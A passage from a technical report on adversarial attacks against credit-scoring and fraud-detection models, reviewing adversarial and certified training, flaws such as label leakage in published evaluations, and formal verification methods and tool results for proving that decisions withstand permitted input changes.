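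The last column may be a poor measure of resistance to attack. In the CAPGD test, the network's score after filtering equalled its clean score to three decimal places on both IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, which suggests that the score is calculated from the unaltered records when the altered ones are invalid. If so, the filtered ranking mostly shows which model performs best without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run this comparison with repair and frozen fields, so their results don't show which model family would best withstand a realistic attacker.

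A model's ranking can also depend on the attack. On the CCFD card data, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump starts from a record that already gets the wanted decision, so larger changes to the records may explain part of the gap. On a single LendingClub network, Dogoulis and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 51 per cent under C-PGD, 47 per cent under ordinary PGD, 40 per cent under their own method and 31 per cent under CAPGD. CAPGD also broke the data's rules by far the most in their test, so some of the extra decisions it changed would not pass a lender's checks.

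### Effects on predicted risk and expected loss

Lenders use predicted risks to set interest rates and reserves as well as to approve loans, so an attack can do harm without changing the approval decision. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, measured this on an unnamed credit-default dataset. The model was a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.05 in standardised units.

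AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658 and accuracy from 81.3 to 74.3 per cent. The predicted risks also became less reliable, with the expected calibration error rising from 0.045 to 0.081. This error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates when loans are grouped into bands by predicted risk.

The expected loss on a loan is:

```
expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed
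```

A lender that sets aside its expected loss holds $600 against a $10,000 loan with a 10 per cent risk of default and a 60 per cent loss on default. If an applicant's false figures lower the predicted risk to 5 per cent, the lender sets aside only $300, although the real risk has not changed.

In Baviskar's test, the attack raised the portfolio's expected loss by 5 per cent and the loss it would exceed only one time in twenty by 2 per cent. These appear to be increases in estimated rather than actual loss, because the formula uses predicted probabilities and the borrowers did not change. The attack pushed each record towards the wrong answer, so it raised the predicted risk of borrowers who would repay, whereas applicants who lie lower their predicted risk. Baviskar also found more missed defaults among high-risk accounts, the more expensive mistake for a lender, but the 5 per cent figure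 does not measure the cost of those mistakes.

The same paper reports that explanations of the model's scores shifted before AUC fell much, and suggests using such shifts as an early warning. It gives no figures for the shift, so a bank would have to test the idea on its own model first.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches a model with altered records instead of, or as well as, the originals. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that make the average loss on past cases as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each case:

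```
minimise over θ the average over all cases (x, y) of
    [ the maximum over x′ in S(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ]
```

Here y is the true outcome and S(x) is the perturbation set. This is called a min-max problem because the inner part looks for the most damaging change and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. In practice, training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of past cases.
2. Attack each one, using the network's current weights.
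3. Keep the true outcome for each altered record, so that a defaulter with an inflated income still counts as a defaulter.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered records, often mixed with unaltered ones.
5. Repeat with new attacks, because the old ones target weights that no longer exist.

An attack may miss the most damaging change, so the result doesn't guarantee that the network is robust. If step 2 uses a weak attack, retraining can also prepare the network for the wrong attacks.

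The small network illustrates how much retraining can achieve. Suppose A repaid and B defaulted. A's approval is safe up to a change of 0.067 in each field, and B's refusal is safe up to 0.033. If training lowers the last constant in the score from −0.1 to −0.15, A's score becomes 0.15 and B's becomes −0.15. Both decisions are then safe up to 0.05, which is less protection than A's had before and more than B's had.

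Training cannot protect both decisions against larger changes. A and B are 0.1 apart in each field, so with a budget of 0.05 or more, both can be changed to show an income of $55,000 and utilisation of 45 per cent. Any network will give these identical applications the same decision, which will be wrong for one of them. A lender that wants more protection needs an input that separates A from B, or a document check that narrows the budget.

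Retraining raised the AUC of Baviskar's network by about 0.008 both on clean data (from 0.735 to 0.743) and under a PGD attack (from 0.658 to 0.666). The attack still lowered AUC by about 0.077, so retraining made the ranking slightly better but not more robust. Retraining improved calibration more, reducing the calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03.

### When a defended model scores too well

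Niewzwaag and colleagues tested retraining more broadly, using LendingClub data. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers and a transformer adapted to tables. They attacked these models with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.1 on fields scaled from 0 to 1. All the attacks could change only fields an applicant might manipulate.

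For each model they trained one version on unaltered loans, one against each attack and one against a mixture. In the retrained versions, a fifth of the training records were altered. The neural network's AUC, averaged over five splits of the data, was:

| Trained against | Unaltered test | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
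| FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| PGD | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
| Noise | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Mixture | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

In the first row, PGD caused a moderate loss, lowering the network's AUC from 0.901 to 0.872 and the share of defaulters it caught from 77.3 to 69.7 per cent. In a test split of about 62,600 loans, that means roughly 900 more bad loans approved. DeepFool did more harm to the transformer, cutting the share of defaulters it caught from 75.9 to 50.5 per cent.

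Two results in the FGSM and PGD rows look suspiciously high. After retraining, the network's AUC on attacked loans was 0.95 to 0.96, above its AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered ones. A perfect defence would make the model rank borrowers as well as it does without an attack. It can do better only if the alteration itself carries information about who will default.

In this test, the researchers used FGSM and PGD to try to make defaulters look like good borrowers, and altered only the defaulters' files. The network trained on unaltered data therefore recognised 82.5 per cent of good borrowers under every gradient attack, the same as before. A model trained on data altered in this way can learn that an altered file means a default. This is called label leakage, because the input reveals the answer the model is supposed to predict.

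Retraining on attacked files can inflate a model's AUC. Suppose 200 borrowers all have the same income and utilisation of 50 per cent, and half of them default. No model can tell them apart, so AUC is 0.5. An attack then lowers every defaulter's recorded utilisation to 40 per cent. A model retrained on these files learns that 40 per cent means default, and its AUC rises to 1. If the lender used it, the model would reject honest borrowers whose utilisation really is 40 per cent.

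Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns to recognise the shift, and regard the smaller gain from DeepFool training as a more genuine improvement. After FGSM training, their logistic regression model caught 71.0 per cent of defaulters from their unaltered files and 86.8 per cent from the altered ones. But logistic regression scores each borrower with a weighted sum, so changes calculated from the model's own weights to make defaulters look safer can never increase the share it catches. The altered files must therefore have come from a different model, presumably the one trained on unaltered loans. An attacker who knew the retrained model would choose other changes, and the high scores don't show how many defaulters it would then catch.

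A tester can avoid both problems by recalculating the attack against the retrained model and by altering good borrowers' files too. Altering those files is realistic, because people who go on to repay also round up their incomes. It does not work if the attack changes good borrowers' files in the opposite direction, since the direction of the change then reveals the outcome. That may have happened to some extent in FraudBench. On LendingClub, with repair and frozen fields, adversarial training raised the network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the original network's 0.308 with no attack. On IEEE-CIS, the retrained network reached 0.453 under attack, compared with the original network's 0.433 with no attack.

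The clean AUC of about 0.90 in the peer-to-peer study also looks high. Djilani and colleagues got about 0.71 on LendingClub loans with two recent models. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their study on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform, their network's clean AUC was 0.698. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) warn in *Tabular Bench* that many prepared versions of the LendingClub data contain information that reveals the outcome. It is unclear whether the peer-to-peer study used such a version, but a lender should not expect its own model to reach 0.90.

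On the Prosper loans the undefended network lost more, falling from 0.698 to 0.587 under PGD. After PGD training it scored 0.822 on attacked loans and 0.703 on unaltered ones, an even stronger sign of leakage. On both platforms, training against FGSM also helped against PGD, which uses the same gradient. Training against FGSM or PGD did not improve resistance to noise, and training against noise did not help against gradient attacks. A lender that retrains and tests with the same attack will therefore overestimate its protection.

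### Large gains and failed models

The evidence from Simonetto and colleagues is more convincing, because their tests use the stronger CAA attack and enforce the data's rules. Their benchmark covers more than 200 models on five datasets. On LendingClub they attacked only loans that ended in default, and measured the share of these that each model still flagged. The five rows are different neural-network designs for tables, and the figures are percentages:

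| Model | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The five credit models scored between 66 and 70 per cent before the attack and between 0 and 54 per cent under it, so a lender cannot judge robustness from ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more robust but helped VIME little. It severely degraded STG, which was the most robust of the five without it, and TabNet, which afterwards flagged no bad loans.

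A lender should report how many good borrowers a retrained model refuses, alongside its robustness, because a useless model that refused every applicant would still flag 100 per cent of bad loans, with or without an attack. Adversarial training may have made TabNet over-predict the attacked class on the benchmark's hospital data, where its score on that class without any attack rose from 79.8 to 98.4 per cent.

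Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding synthetic records to the training data. The simplest method, which builds a new record from half the fields of one case and half those of another with the same outcome, gave the most robust adversarially trained model in 7 of 20 combinations of model design and dataset. Using no synthetic records was best in only 4. No method was best in every combination, so a bank would have to try several on its own data.

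Other results in the benchmark support FraudBench's main lesson. For models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them, so a lender cannot use a good result against the first kind to predict one against the second.

### Retraining a tabular foundation model

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN predict from a set of example records, called the context, so a defender can change either the model's weights or the context.

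Djilani and colleagues tried both on TabPFNv2 and a similar model, TabICL. To harden the context, they replaced its records with attacked versions, kept the true outcomes and repeated this for up to 20 rounds, leaving the weights alone. The table shows the percentage of bad LendingClub loans that TabPFNv2 flagged:

| Version | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
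| Weights retrained against CAA | 62.7 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| Context hardened against CAPGD | 55.8 | 42.0 | 14.7 |
| Context hardened against CAA | 60.4 | 49.3 | 41.2 |

Changing the weights barely helped, but hardening the context against CAA more than quadrupled the share of bad loans the model still caught under that attack. The share of refused loans that were really bad stayed almost the same, at 33.4 per cent compared with 33.9, so the gain did not come from refusing everyone. The score under attack stayed below the score without an attack, so there is no sign of the leakage seen in the peer-to-peer study.

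The third row shows that testing only with a gradient attack can mislead. This version looks almost twice as robust as the original against CAPGD, but CAA, which adds an evolutionary search, still defeats it in most cases. Retraining TabICL's weights against CAPGD made it less robust to CAA, lowering the share it caught from 10.2 to 4.3 per cent.

Even the best hardened version fell well short of an adversarially trained TabTransformer, which caught about 70 per cent of bad loans under the same attack. The original foundation models are not unusually weak, since XGBoost caught 10.3 per cent in these tests and a random forest caught 27.5 per cent.

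All these figures are for an attacker who has the bank's context records. Djilani and colleagues also prepared attacks on a copy of TabPFNv2 with a different context, then ran them against the real model. When the attacker's copy used 10,000 loans from the same platform, the real model caught 32.6 per cent of the attacked bad loans, compared with 9.2 per cent when the attacker had the exact context. When the attacker had only a tenth of the real context, the model caught 46.0 per cent. Keeping the context secret therefore limits the damage, but an outsider with similar loans can still do a lot of harm.

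### Cheaper defences

Zeng and colleagues tested screening inputs and combining models as alternatives to retraining. Their screen moved any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It did not help the LendingClub network, and it lowered PR-AUC under attack on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. An attack that changes a value by 0.1 standard deviations rarely pushes it past the limit, so the screen had little to correct. The screen can also distort genuine extreme values, such as a very large payment.

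The ensemble did worse than the network alone, scoring 0.030 under attack on IEEE-CIS with repair and frozen fields, where the network scored 0.412. Adversarial training was the best of the defences tested for the network on all three datasets that have rules. Simonetto and colleagues describe it as the only type of defence that researchers recognise as reliable, since the others have failed once attackers knew about them and adapted.

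### Public data and simulated attackers

Apart from Baviskar, who does not name the credit data, all these researchers used loans from one lending platform, LendingClub, though they prepared the data in different ways. The LendingClub data cover only applicants whom the platform had approved. A bank's model also has to judge people the bank would refuse, and they have the strongest reason to alter an application. The published flip rates could be too high or too low for those applicants.

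The results also rest on few training runs. Zeng and colleagues trained each model with three seeds, which they acknowledge may be too few for very rare fraud. Djilani and colleagues repeated each attack five times against the same trained models, so their narrow error margins reflect variation between attack runs, not between training runs. This matters for a lender that retrains every quarter, because adversarial training has severely weakened some models and greatly improved others on the same data.

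Every attacker in these studies is a computer program that works within limits the researchers chose, usually with full access to the model. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses and compare defences, but it cannot show how many applicants or thieves would find the same changes, or what they would gain. None of these studies reports an attack on a model that a bank, lender or payment firm was using, so their flip rates cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks happen or how much money they cost.

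## Proving by calculation that no permitted change flips the decision

Even if an attack finds no permitted change that flips the decision, one may still exist. A verifier can often settle the question for a given application, because it calculates over all permitted changes at once instead of trying them one at a time.

### Proved, counterexample or undecided

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists three results that a formal method can give: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. A proof shows that no permitted change flips the decision, and it serves as the certificate for that application. A counterexample is a permitted change to the application that flips the decision, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. An inconclusive answer means that the calculation was too rough or ran out of time.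 The lender cannot count that decision towards certified accuracy, but has no grounds to call it a failure, because it may still be robust.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a permitted change could flip the decision. It is complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They run quickly and leave the harder cases undecided.

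### Interval bounds

The simplest method carries a lowest and a highest value for each quantity through the network. Applicant A has an income of 0.60 and utilisation of 0.40. With a budget of 0.05 for each field, the ranges are:

```
x            from 0.55 to 0.65
y            from 0.35 to 0.45
2x − y       from 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65  to  1.30 − 0.35 = 0.95
x + y − 0.5  from 0.40 to 0.60
```

Both ReLU inputs stay positive, so h1 is at least 0.65 and h2 is at most 0.60. The score subtracts h2, so its lower bound combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2:

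```
0.65 − 0.60 − 0.1 = −0.05
```

This bound is below the cut-off of 0, so it does not settle whether a permitted change can flip A's approval. It is not a counterexample, because no single application produces both extremes. The lowest h1 requires an income of 0.55 and the highest h2 an income of 0.65. The interval method combines these extremes because it bounds each unit separately.

Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, but their error grows from layer to layer. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) measured this on ACAS Xu, a set of networks with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The interval bounds in a commercial MathWorks library gave a proof in none of 40 checks. A method that tracks how the units depend on the same inputs gave a proof in 19 of them and took less than a second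 on average.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep a formula in x and y for each unit instead of two numbers. Both of A's units are active throughout the range, so the score is exactly x − 2y + 0.4. It is lowest when income is lowest and utilisation highest:

```
0.55 − 2 × 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.05
```

The lowest possible score is above the cut-off, which proves that no change of up to 0.05 in each field can turn A's approval into a refusal.

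With a budget of 0.08, both units stay active and the formula's lowest value is −0.04, at (0.52, 0.48). This is the altered version of A's application that the network rejected earlier, so it is a real counterexample. For a budget of ε, the interval bound for A is 0.2 − 5ε and the linear bound is 0.2 − 3ε. Intervals therefore prove that the approval holds only up to a budget of 0.04, while linear bounds prove it up to 0.067, which is A's exact safe radius.

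### When a unit may be on or off

A fourth applicant, D, has an income of $35,000 and utilisation of 10 per cent, or (0.35, 0.10), and scores 0.50. Suppose D wants a larger loan, for which the lender has raised the cut-off to 0.15, and the budget is 0.1 for each field. Income then runs from 0.25 to 0.45 and utilisation from 0 to 0.20:

```
2x − y       from 0.30 to 0.90    always on
x + y − 0.5  from −0.25 to 0.15   on or off
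```

The interval bound is 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. At the old cut-off of 0, this would have proved that no permitted change flips the decision, but at 0.15 it doesn't settle whether one can.

Linear bounds run into a difficulty with the second unit, because no single formula describes it. Verifiers call such a unit unstable and replace it with a looser description, known as a relaxation. Write z for x + y − 0.5. The true h2 is 0 up to z = 0 and then rises with z. The relaxation lets h2 take any value that is at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the straight line joining the two ends of the range:

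```
h2 ≤ 0.15 × (z + 0.25) / 0.40 = 0.375z + 0.09375
```

Putting this upper line into the score gives a formula that can never exceed the true score:

```
score ≥ (2x − y) − 0.375(x + y − 0.5) − 0.09375 − 0.1
      = 1.625x − 1.375y − 0.00625
```

It reaches its lowest value, 0.125, at x = 0.25 and y = 0.20. This is much closer than the interval bound to the value needed for a proof, but still 0.025 too low.

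The remaining step is to split the unit into its two cases and calculate each one separately:

```
off:  h2 = 0,            score = 2x − y − 0.1   ≥ 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.1 = 0.20
on:   h2 = x + y − 0.5,  score = x − 2y + 0.4   ≥ 0.25 − 0.40 + 0.4 = 0.25
```

One of the two cases must hold, so D's score cannot fall below 0.20, and the approval is proved.

| Method | Lower bound on D's score | Answer at a cut-off of 0.15 |
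|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.05 | undecided |
| Relaxed ReLU | 0.125 | undecided |
| Split into two cases | 0.20 | proved |

### Handing the problem to a solver

A general-purpose solver can do the splitting if the lender writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a problem with a linear quantity to minimise, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. For a unit with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the constraints are:

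```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u × a
h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)
a is 0 or 1
```

The variable a is either 0 or 1. If a = 0, the third line forces h to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth line becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second gives h = z. For D's unstable unit, l is −0.25 and u is 0.15. The solver minimises h1 − h2 − 0.1 within the budgets and returns 0.20.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints give exactly the sloping line of the relaxation, and the answer drops back to 0.125. Tight values of l and u bring this line closer to the unit's true output. They also show that some units are always on or always off and so need no switch.

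*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reverses the problem and maximises the lead of the wrong class. The network is robust if the highest possible lead is below zero. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes MIPVerify, a verifier built on this encoding, as sound and complete, with computation that grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

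Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead check whether any permitted change flips the decision. For D, they check whether any income from 0.25 to 0.45 and utilisation from 0 to 0.20 give a score below 0.15. If no such pair exists, the approval is proved. Marabou, which Casadio and colleagues used on their clothing network, is one such solver. According to *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025), it accepts arbitrary linear properties but can end without an answer, for instance when it runs out of time.

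### Adding frozen fields, categories and rules

Much of a lender's specification fits directly into these constraints. Each field can have its own budget, which sets its range, and a frozen field has a range of zero width. If A's income is frozen, for example, the proof that failed at 0.08 succeeds, because the score can then fall no lower than 0.04.

For a one-hot category, each entry becomes a 0-or-1 variable, and the entries must add up to 1:

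```
car + home_improvement + debt_consolidation = 1
```

Setting one of them to 0 forbids that option. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) encodes credit records in a similar way for a solver that handles only true-or-false variables. Every category must have exactly one option. Each number becomes a row of bits that record which thresholds it has passed, so a budget becomes a limit on how many bits may differ.

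Some verifiers accept only continuous ranges of numbers. The lender can then let each option vary between 0 and 1, which adds impossible records such as a loan that is half for a car and half for a kitchen. A proof over this larger set still holds for the real records, but a counterexample may be one of the impossible ones. Alternatively, the lender can check each combination of options separately. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, warn that 11 categorical fields with 10 options each give 10¹¹ combinations. If the specification allows only one of those fields to change at a time, which is a realistic limit for applicants, 100 combinations remain, including the original, and these are few enough to check.

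The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts is a linear inequality and can be added to the calculation unchanged. The instalment formula is harder because it multiplies the loan amount by a factor that depends on the rate and the term. If the specification fixes both the rate and the term, the factor is constant and the formula becomes linear. At 1 per cent a month over 36 months, for example, the instalment is 0.033214 times the amount. If the borrower can choose between two terms, the lender can write one equation for each and use a binary variable to select between them.

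If the rate can change as well as the amount, the instalment formula multiplies two varying quantities, so no linear equation represents it exactly. The verifier can soundly replace the formula with a range that contains every true instalment. For amounts from $9,500 to $10,500 and monthly rates from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, every 36-month instalment lies between $310 and $355. Using this range keeps all valid records but also admits impossible ones, such as a $10,500 loan with an instalment of $310. If the verifier cannot prove that the decision stays the same across this larger set, the lender can divide the rates into narrower bands and repeat the calculation for each.

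Newer tools can also handle some non-linear rules directly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the common format for specifications, added non-linear operations in 2026. On a non-linear benchmark about adaptive cruise control, the best tool answered all 50 questions. None of the competition's 30 benchmarks is financial, so none tests the instalment formula.

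### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers combine quick bounds with splitting, a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a bound on the score over the whole perturbation set.
2. If the bound is on the right side of the cut-off, stop with a proof.
3. If an attack finds a permitted point on the wrong side, stop with a counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the set in two and repeat the procedure for each part.

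Splitting can rescue even interval bounds. They left A undecided at ε = 0.05, but three smaller ranges are enough for a proof:

| Income | Utilisation | Lowest h1 | Highest h2 | Bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55–0.65 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 | split utilisation |
| 0.55–0.65 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 | proved |
| 0.55–0.65 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 | split income |
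| 0.55–0.60 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.00 | proved |
| 0.60–0.65 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 | proved |

Dividing the inputs works well when there are only a few fields. With 50 fields, halving each one once would produce more than a quadrillion boxes, so verifiers for wider networks usually split unstable units instead, as in D's case. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that complete verifiers can be seen as forms of branch and bound. They differ mainly in how they calculate bounds and choose the next split.

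### How hard an exact answer can be

Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so 20 of them may require more than a million. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies checks of this kind on ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is a counterexample, or a list of which units are on, from which a linear program can find one. A "yes" answer may have no short evidence, because the proof has to exclude every pattern of units. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem in that class. Checking monotonicity is equally hard.

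This result applies to the worst possible network. Wurm's proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, and a trained credit model under a small budget may be far easier to verify. At ε = 0.05, network A has no unstable units, so one linear formula gives the exact answer. The difficulty depends on how many units can switch within the budget, so proofs become slower as budgets grow.

Credit networks in published studies are also small. The LendingClub stand-in that Sarkar and colleagues trained has 160 hidden units, and Baviskar's network has 192. Complete verification has worked on networks in this size range. A model like Nubank's nuFormer, which processes a whole transaction history, is much harder to verify.

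Whether a check finishes in time also depends on the algorithm. In the *NNV3* comparison, the exact method ran past its 15-minute limit on 17 of the 40 ACAS Xu checks. At this year's competition, three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### What current tools can solve

α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won that competition. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). It calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts the relaxations to tighten the bounds as far as it can, and then splits any cases still undecided. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

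Two of the benchmarks resemble credit models in size. ACAS Xu has already appeared above. The other, safeNLP, uses networks with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units that classify sentences, and allows 20 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems some of the tools solved, by proof or by counterexample:

| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | safeNLP (1,080) | Whole regular track (3,373) | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
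|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 1,080 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 1,080 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 1,047 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 963 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 823 | 1,551 | 14 |

Given these results, a bank could plausibly get a definite answer for nearly every application it runs through a small ReLU network. That answer may be that a permitted change flips the decision. On safeNLP, 662 of the 1,080 answers were counterexamples of this kind, although the developers had trained both networks to resist PGD. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because each perturbation set is a box drawn around several rewordings.

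SuperSimple, a baseline built by a competition organiser, shows what the splitting adds. It runs a PGD attack and then calculates linear bounds once, without splitting. On safeNLP its attack found all 662 counterexamples, but its bounds proved only 161 of the 418 robust cases. On ACAS Xu the attack found 38 of 47 counterexamples. On a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples where PGD would be unlikely to find them, it found none, while the complete verifier α,β-CROWN found 45.

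A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. A lender can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, but has no equally simple way to check a claim that no counterexample exists. The competition has to accept a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it. On a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the competition accepted ACT's results, but ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a lender can run two independent verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

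Tools can also disagree because of rounding. On the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one property received both answers. The organisers penalised neither tool. Their rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the specification by up to 0.0001, which presumably explains the overlap. A proof like the one in the fourth row of the branch-and-bound table, where the bound is exactly at the cut-off, should therefore include a small safety margin.

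### Proofs on credit data

Few researchers have published proofs for networks trained on credit data, and most who have were studying fairness. They check whether a decision stays the same when the applicant's gender or age changes, sometimes together with small changes to other fields. Passing the combined check implies ordinary local robustness for the numerical fields, so the results give lenders some idea of what to expect.

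The most detailed figures come from *NNV3*. They concern Adult Census, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which researchers often use as a stand-in for financial data. The networks are tiny. One has hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the other has a single layer of 50. The verifier switched the person's gender and let the numerical fields vary by up to ε:

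| ε | 16 + 8 units: proved | Seconds per person | 50 units: proved | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.9 | 86% | 2.6 |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.4 | 82% | 10.1 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 | 71% | 21.8 |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.4 | 50% | 39.7 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 | 27% | 98.7 |

The larger network has about twice as many units as the smaller but took 18 times as long at the largest budget. At that rate, checking 100,000 applications would take one machine almost four months, compared with about three days at ε = 0.01. The lender can divide the work among many machines because each application is a separate problem. The table gives only the share of cases proved, so the rest may be real failures or undecided.

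*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, applied exact analysis to German Credit, a set of 1,000 bank customers, and to Bank Marketing, which records responses to a sales campaign. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the online guide to the tool, gives approximate results. The verifier proved 77 per cent of German Credit decisions unchanged when only gender changed, and about 80 per cent when other fields could also move by 0.02. If the records and network are the same, at least one of these figures must be imprecise, because allowing more changes cannot make more decisions provable. The guide also gives about 65 per cent for the 50-unit Adult network at ε = 0.02, where *NNV3* reports 84 per cent. These discrepancies make the German Credit figures unsuitable as a benchmark for banks.

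Other work on German Credit attempts proofs that cover large regions of the input space instead of the neighbourhood of one applicant. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) took between two minutes and almost two hours per network with interval bounds. *Fairify* (2022) divides the input space into partitions and gives a separate answer for each, which may be "unknown". It covers 25 networks for German Credit, Bank Marketing and Adult Census.

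Kresse and colleagues replaced the usual weighted sums with networks of simple logic gates, which suit a solver better. They looked for the confidence level above which no change of gender or ethnicity could alter any decision. With 50 gates in each of three layers, every German Credit query took less than ten seconds. With more than 100 gates per layer, the solver exceeded the eight-hour limit on the German Credit models but finished on all the other datasets. German Credit is probably harder partly because it has 16 fields, the most of the five datasets.

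None of these proofs uses LendingClub data or budgets based on how far incomes are misstated. The competition results suggest that such proofs are feasible for small networks, but a lender that wants one will have to write the specification and run the verifier itself.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often but does not necessarily make proofs easier. Certified training aims at the proof directly. Where adversarial training uses the worst alteration that an attack can find, certified training uses a calculated limit on how bad any alteration could be:

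```
minimise over θ the average over all cases (x, y) of
    [ an upper bound on loss(θ, x′, y) for every x′ in S(x) ]
```

The bound often comes from intervals because they are quick enough to recalculate at every training step. For A at ε = 0.05, interval-based training would use −0.05 as the lowest possible score, although the true minimum is 0.05. Training would therefore keep adjusting weights that are already good enough. It favours networks without units that push the score in opposite directions, as h1 and h2 do when income rises. A network that computed x − 2y + 0.4 in a single unit would make the same decision for A, and its interval bound would be exact. Ruling out networks with more internal cancellation leaves fewer ways to fit the data, so accuracy usually falls.

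The best recent figures come from image recognition. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks with a method that mixes attacks and interval bounds. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each image. Budgets are fractions of the full brightness scale of a pixel:

| Images and budget | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
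|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Quadrupling the budget lowered the normal network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. A bank could not accept a drop that large, but its budgets and data are different, and the credit studies above don't report how much certified training lowers accuracy.

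The timeouts also make it risky to rank models by certified accuracy. At the smaller budget, the normal network looks more robust than the wide one, at 66.0 per cent certified accuracy against 60.3. If every timed-out case were robust, the figures would be 72.6 and 74.6, and the order would reverse. A lender comparing two certified models should also ask for the share of undecided cases.

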